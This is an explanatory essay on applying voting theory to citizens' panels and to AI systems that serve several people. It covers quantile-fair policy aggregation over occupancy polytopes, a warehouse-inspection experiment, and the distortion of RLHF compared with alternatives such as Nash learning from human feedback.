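The main practical objection is that nobody can draw a real panel this way. Organisers can invite people at random but can't make them come, and some groups, such as highly educated people, are more likely to volunteer. Giving all volunteers the same chance would carry this bias over to the panel, so organisers set quotas for characteristics such as gender, age and education. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020), by Bailey Flanigan, Procaccia and others, points out that the selection methods then in use did not guarantee volunteers even a minimum chance of a seat. Flanigan and colleagues later developed a method that chooses among the panels that meet the quotas and makes the lowest chance of selection among volunteers as high as possible.

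Both of Ebadian's papers on panels instead assume that organisers can draw from the whole population and that everyone they pick will serve. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) treats this as a separate model from the one with volunteers. In the 2022 paper, Ebadian and colleagues acknowledge the difference and say they are taking a longer-term view, with proposals for legislatures chosen by lot in mind. Their guarantees for uniform selection don't hold for a biased pool of volunteers.

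Ebadian and Micha also suggest how to adapt their algorithm. Organisers could form the groups from data about the whole population, work out which volunteers belong to each, and add a quota of one member per group. Flanigan's method could then choose a panel that meets these and the usual quotas as far as possible. The usual quotas would still be needed, because an all-male panel can be in the core even if half the population are women.

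This is a plausible way to use the idea, but volunteers would no longer have equal chances of being selected, and some sets of quotas may be impossible to meet together. The published tests draw from whole datasets rather than from volunteers. Quotas also can't correct for differences that the organisers haven't measured, such as an unusual interest in politics. Unlike uniform selection, FairGreedyCapture needs a metric, so somebody has to decide how much a difference in age should count compared with a difference in income.

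## Policy aggregation: one AI system for people who disagree

Unlike a citizens' assembly or an election, which produces one decision at a time, an AI system that serves several people makes many small decisions in a row, and each one changes the situation for the next. Alamdari and colleagues apply voting theory to such systems in a paper that lists Alamdari and Ebadian as equal contributors. The team presented the work at NeurIPS 2024, at the main conference and at a workshop on pluralistic alignment, which is about AI that reflects many people's values instead of one person's.

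Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to fine-tune language models, treats disagreement between people as noise around one true answer. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer and colleagues pointed out that applying voting theory to AI first requires deciding what the options are. The options might be all possible settings of a neural network, which nobody could compare, the possible responses to one prompt, or lotteries over responses.

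Alamdari and colleagues treat policies as the options. A policy specifies how likely the system is to take each action in each state. The setting is a Markov decision process, a model with fixed states, actions and transition probabilities. These are the same for everyone, but each person has their own reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state.

### Adding up rewards

The obvious approach, choosing the policy with the highest total reward across everybody, can leave some people with nothing. Suppose Ana and Ben share a robot that spends each hour either gardening or cooking. Ana gets a reward of 3 only when it gardens, and Ben gets a reward of 2 only when it cooks. Gardening has the higher total, so the robot never cooks. If Ben's reward for cooking were 4 instead of 2, the robot would never garden.

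In both cases, Ben's favourite policy is for the robot to cook all day, so someone who watched him use it alone couldn't tell whether his reward was 2 or 4. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's rewards from their behaviour, has this limit in general, because multiplying all of someone's rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, never changes which policy is best for that person. Alamdari and colleagues therefore look for rules whose results don't depend on such changes.

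Rankings meet this requirement. In principle, each person could rank all the policies, and any voting rule could then pick a winner. But an environment with 243 states and 6 actions has about $10^{189}$ policies, not counting those that choose actions at random.

### Volume instead of rank

The solution represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the system takes each action in each state. For the robot, these frequencies are the shares of time it spends on the two tasks, so the policies form a line from all gardening to all cooking. With more states and actions, they form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, called the occupancy polytope. Its points satisfy linear conditions: no frequency is negative, the frequencies add up to 1, and the system enters each state as often as it leaves.

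Person $i$'s average reward from a policy $\pi$ is

$$J_i(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,R_i(s,a),$$

where $d_\pi(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $R_i(s,a)$ is the person's reward for it. Because this is a weighted sum, the policies that someone likes equally lie on a flat slice through the polytope. Better policies are on one side and worse ones on the other. The volume of the worse side, as a share of the whole, takes the place of a rank. Doubling Ben's rewards doesn't move any of his slices.

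This leads to a fairness condition that Babichenko and colleagues had introduced for dividing indivisible items. A policy is q-quantile fair if every person finds it at least as good as a fraction q of all policies. Alamdari and colleagues also describe such a policy as being in everyone's "top q-fraction", but that conflicts with their formula, which puts a policy with q = 0.9 in everyone's top tenth.

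### Why 37 percent is always possible

Some policy always achieves q of at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, however many people there are and whatever they want. The proof uses the centroid, the point where the polytope would balance if it were a solid object. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex body in $d$ dimensions leaves at least

$$\left(\frac{d}{d+1}\right)^d$$

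of the volume on each side. This share shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, but it never falls below 1/e. The policy at the centroid is therefore at least as good, for any person, as 37 percent of all policies.

Suppose the robot has three tasks, and Ana, Ben and Cara each dislike a different one and don't mind the other two. The possible policies form a triangle. If the robot divides its time equally, it spends a third of its time on the task Ana dislikes. Policies that spend at least a third of the time on that task are no better for her, and they form a smaller triangle with sides two thirds as long. Its area is 4/9 of the whole, so q is 4/9, which equals Grünbaum's bound for two dimensions. No policy can do better for all three people, because any other division gives somebody more than a third of the task they dislike. If the robot spent half its time on the task Ana dislikes,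 for example, only a quarter of all policies would be no better for her.

The same argument works for any number of actions, so no better general guarantee is possible. Alamdari and colleagues try to prove this with an example in which each person *likes* a different action. The example fails because, with three actions, dividing the time equally gives everyone 5/9, above the supposed maximum of 4/9. The proof works if each person instead *dislikes* a different action.

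For indivisible items, Babichenko and colleagues had obtained a guarantee half as high, about 18 percent, and had to assume an unproved conjecture. Policies are easier to handle because a system can mix them in any proportion.

### Finding the fairest policy

The centroid takes no account of what people want. Even if everybody wanted the robot to garden all day, it would still divide its time equally. The max-quantile algorithm instead looks for the policy with the highest possible q:

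1. For each person, estimate how their average reward varies across the polytope.
2. Pick a value of q and work out how much reward each person would need for a policy to beat that share of the alternatives.
3. Use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to check whether any policy gives everyone at least that much.
4. Raise q if such a policy exists, lower it if not, and repeat until the range is narrow enough.
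5. Among the policies that achieve the final q, choose the one with the highest total reward.

The last step makes the result Pareto optimal, because any policy that helped someone without hurting anyone would also have qualified and had a higher total. With Ana, Ben and the original two tasks, the algorithm splits the time equally and q is 1/2. A higher q would require spending more than half the time on each task.

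Volume can replace rank in other voting rules too. Hervé Moulin's proportional veto core lets any group with x percent of the people veto x percent of the options. For example, it rules out a policy if 60 percent of the people all prefer the same set of policies to it and that set takes up more than 40 percent of the volume. To find a policy in the core, each of n people in turn removes the policies they like least, about 1/n of the original volume, and the rule picks a policy from those that remain.

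Under approval voting, a person approves of a policy if they consider it at least as good as a chosen share of the others, such as 90 percent. The policy with the most approvals wins. If the share is 1/e or less, there is a policy that everybody approves of. If it is above 7/8, finding the winner is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Neither result covers shares between 1/e and 7/8.

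At 100 percent, people approve only of their favourite policies, as in plurality voting, and even roughly approximating the most popular policy is hard. The proof uses a network in which each person is a point and each link is a state where the system must favour one of the two people it connects, so they can't both get their ideal policy. Finding the most popular policy is then the same as finding the largest set of people with no links between them, which is a well-known hard problem.

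The Borda count becomes the sum of everyone's shares. Alamdari and colleagues suspect that finding its winner is also NP-hard but haven't proved it. They show that a q-quantile fair policy gets at least q times the highest possible Borda score. On their test problem, sampling policies took up to two hours, after which all the rules ran in under ten minutes.

### An inspector and five warehouses

The test problem has one inspector and five warehouses. Each warehouse is normal, at risk or having an incident, which makes 3⁵ = 243 states. At each step, the inspector visits one warehouse or none, so there are six actions. A visit returns a warehouse to normal, while an unvisited warehouse gets worse with a probability between 50 and 80 percent. People care about different warehouses and lose reward when one they care about has an incident.

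The researchers ran ten randomly generated instances of each of two scenarios. In one, ten people each cared about a random set of warehouses. In the other, five people each cared about a different one. The table shows the Gini index of the outcomes (lower is more equal) and their Nash welfare (higher is better). For both measures, the researchers rescaled each person's reward so that their worst policy scored 0 and their best scored 1.

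| Rule | Gini, ten people | Nash welfare, ten people | Gini, five people | Nash welfare, five people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-quantile | 0.063 | 0.647 | 0.019 | 0.536 |
| Borda | 0.103 | 0.680 | 0.023 | 0.536 |
| 90% approval | 0.126 | 0.675 | 0.079 | 0.529 |
| 80% approval | 0.135 | 0.674 | 0.123 | 0.519 |
| Egalitarian (helps the worst-off first) | 0.213 | 0.466 | 0.286 | 0.221 |
| Utilitarian (highest total) | 0.202 | 0.574 | 0.439 | 0.050 |

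Max-quantile produced the most equal results in both scenarios. Borda had higher Nash welfare with ten people, but the difference of 0.033 is only a little larger than the standard errors of about 0.025. The utilitarian rule did especially badly with five people because it almost ignored one of them.

### Problems with scale and volume

The experiment doesn't show whether max-quantile would still have done better than the utilitarian and egalitarian rules if everyone's rewards had first been rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With ten people, the researchers gave each person a random penalty scale between 0.25 and 10, and these two rules used the resulting rewards without rescaling them. The rules therefore favoured some people merely because their numbers were larger. Rescaling would also have removed this problem, without any need to estimate volumes.

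Alamdari and colleagues cite the long-standing doubt among economists and philosophers that utilities can be compared between people. Rescaling assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone. But max-quantile relies on a similar assumption, that two people at the same quantile are equally well off.

Volumes also depend on how the designer describes the options. Suppose the robot's list of actions splits cooking into frying and baking, which Ana and Ben consider equivalent. Most policies now involve more cooking than gardening. Half of them include less than 29 percent gardening, so a policy with 29 percent is now Ana's median, and the max-quantile rule gives her that amount. She loses two fifths of her gardening even though nobody's preferences have changed.

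A bad option can distort the policy more, even if the policy never uses it. In a variant of the original two-task example, the robot can also play the drums. Ben dislikes drumming as much as gardening. For Ana, the drop in reward from cooking to drumming is 99 times as large as the drop from gardening to cooking. The max-quantile policy includes no drumming, but it now cooks 91 percent of the time. Ana still finds it better than 99 percent of all policies, because nearly all of them include some drumming. Rescaling doesn't help, because maximising the lower of the two rescaled rewards would lead to 99 percent cooking.

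People may also misreport their preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that, with three or more possible winners, voters can sometimes gain by doing this under every deterministic voting rule other than a dictatorship. Alamdari and colleagues expect the same to hold for policies. They argue that manipulation would be difficult if the system learned rewards from behaviour, since people would have to work out exactly how to act to mislead it. This is plausible, but it doesn't apply to a system that asks people what they want.

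The researchers also say they would need better algorithms to go beyond thousands of people, states and actions, and their method requires a known environment. These limits exclude language models, for which every possible conversation history is a separate state.

### Later work on quantile fairness

*Fair Reinforcement Learning for Just AI*, presented in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, introduces an algorithm that doesn't directly depend on the number of states or actions. It repeatedly trains a policy on a weighted sum of everyone's rewards and gives more weight to people who are below their target. It still adds up rewards, but the weights come from the fairness condition rather than the size of each person's rewards.

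The new method also compares a policy only with mixtures of people's favourite policies, instead of with the whole polytope. *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Just AI* proves that policies with worthwhile rewards can make up an exponentially small part of the polytope. Almost any decent policy then beats nearly all the others, so quantiles are little help in finding the fairer ones. This happened in the warehouse problem, where the original algorithm reached a q of 0.999. For Ana and Ben, comparing only with mixtures restores the equal split, with or without the drums or the second way of cooking. The 1/e guarantee still holds, and each of n people gets at least 1/n of their maximum reward.

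With ten people and five warehouses, Nash welfare rose from 0.654 to 0.701, but inequality also rose, with the Gini index going from 0.066 to 0.087. The run took about ten minutes on a laptop. The published tests don't go beyond this small problem, and the method still needs a separate reward function for each person.

### Distortion in language-model training

Most other work on social choice and alignment starts from people's comparisons of AI outputs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys this research. Procaccia co-wrote the survey, but it cites *Policy Aggregation* only in an introductory list.

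In RLHF, people choose between pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses with high predicted rewards. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the rewards rank responses by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues explain that this makes the rewards sensitive to near-duplicates. If the data contain many rewordings of one answer, the rewards for other answers can change.

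Distortion applies here too, because comparisons reveal little about how strongly people feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each response is worth between 0 and 1 to a person, and that people choose the better one more reliably when the difference is larger. A number β controls how reliable they are. At β = 1, people pick a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 73 percent of the time, and at β = 5 they do so about 99 percent of the time. If each person makes one comparison, the best distortion that any method can guarantee is

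$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^\beta+1}{e^\beta-1},$$

which is about 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.53 for β = 5. More reliable choices make the guarantee worse, since hesitation is a clue that the difference is small.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It trains a model whose responses people prefer, on average, at least half the time over those of any other model. RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about twice as high for large β, and exponentially worse when training must keep the model close to its original version. These results may not settle how well RLHF performs, however. Haghtalab has since co-written a follow-up subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

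One comparison per person also isn't enough to distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one split in half by strong, opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two are enough under some conditions, which fits Ebadian and Shah's finding that a few extra questions can greatly reduce distortion.

An AI system could also give different people different responses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, achieve the optimal distortion bound for many overlapping groups of users at once. The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

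Personalisation can reduce conflict when each person can have a different coffee or answer. It can't help with the warehouses, because the inspector can visit only one at a time. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation may narrow what people see and reinforce their existing views.
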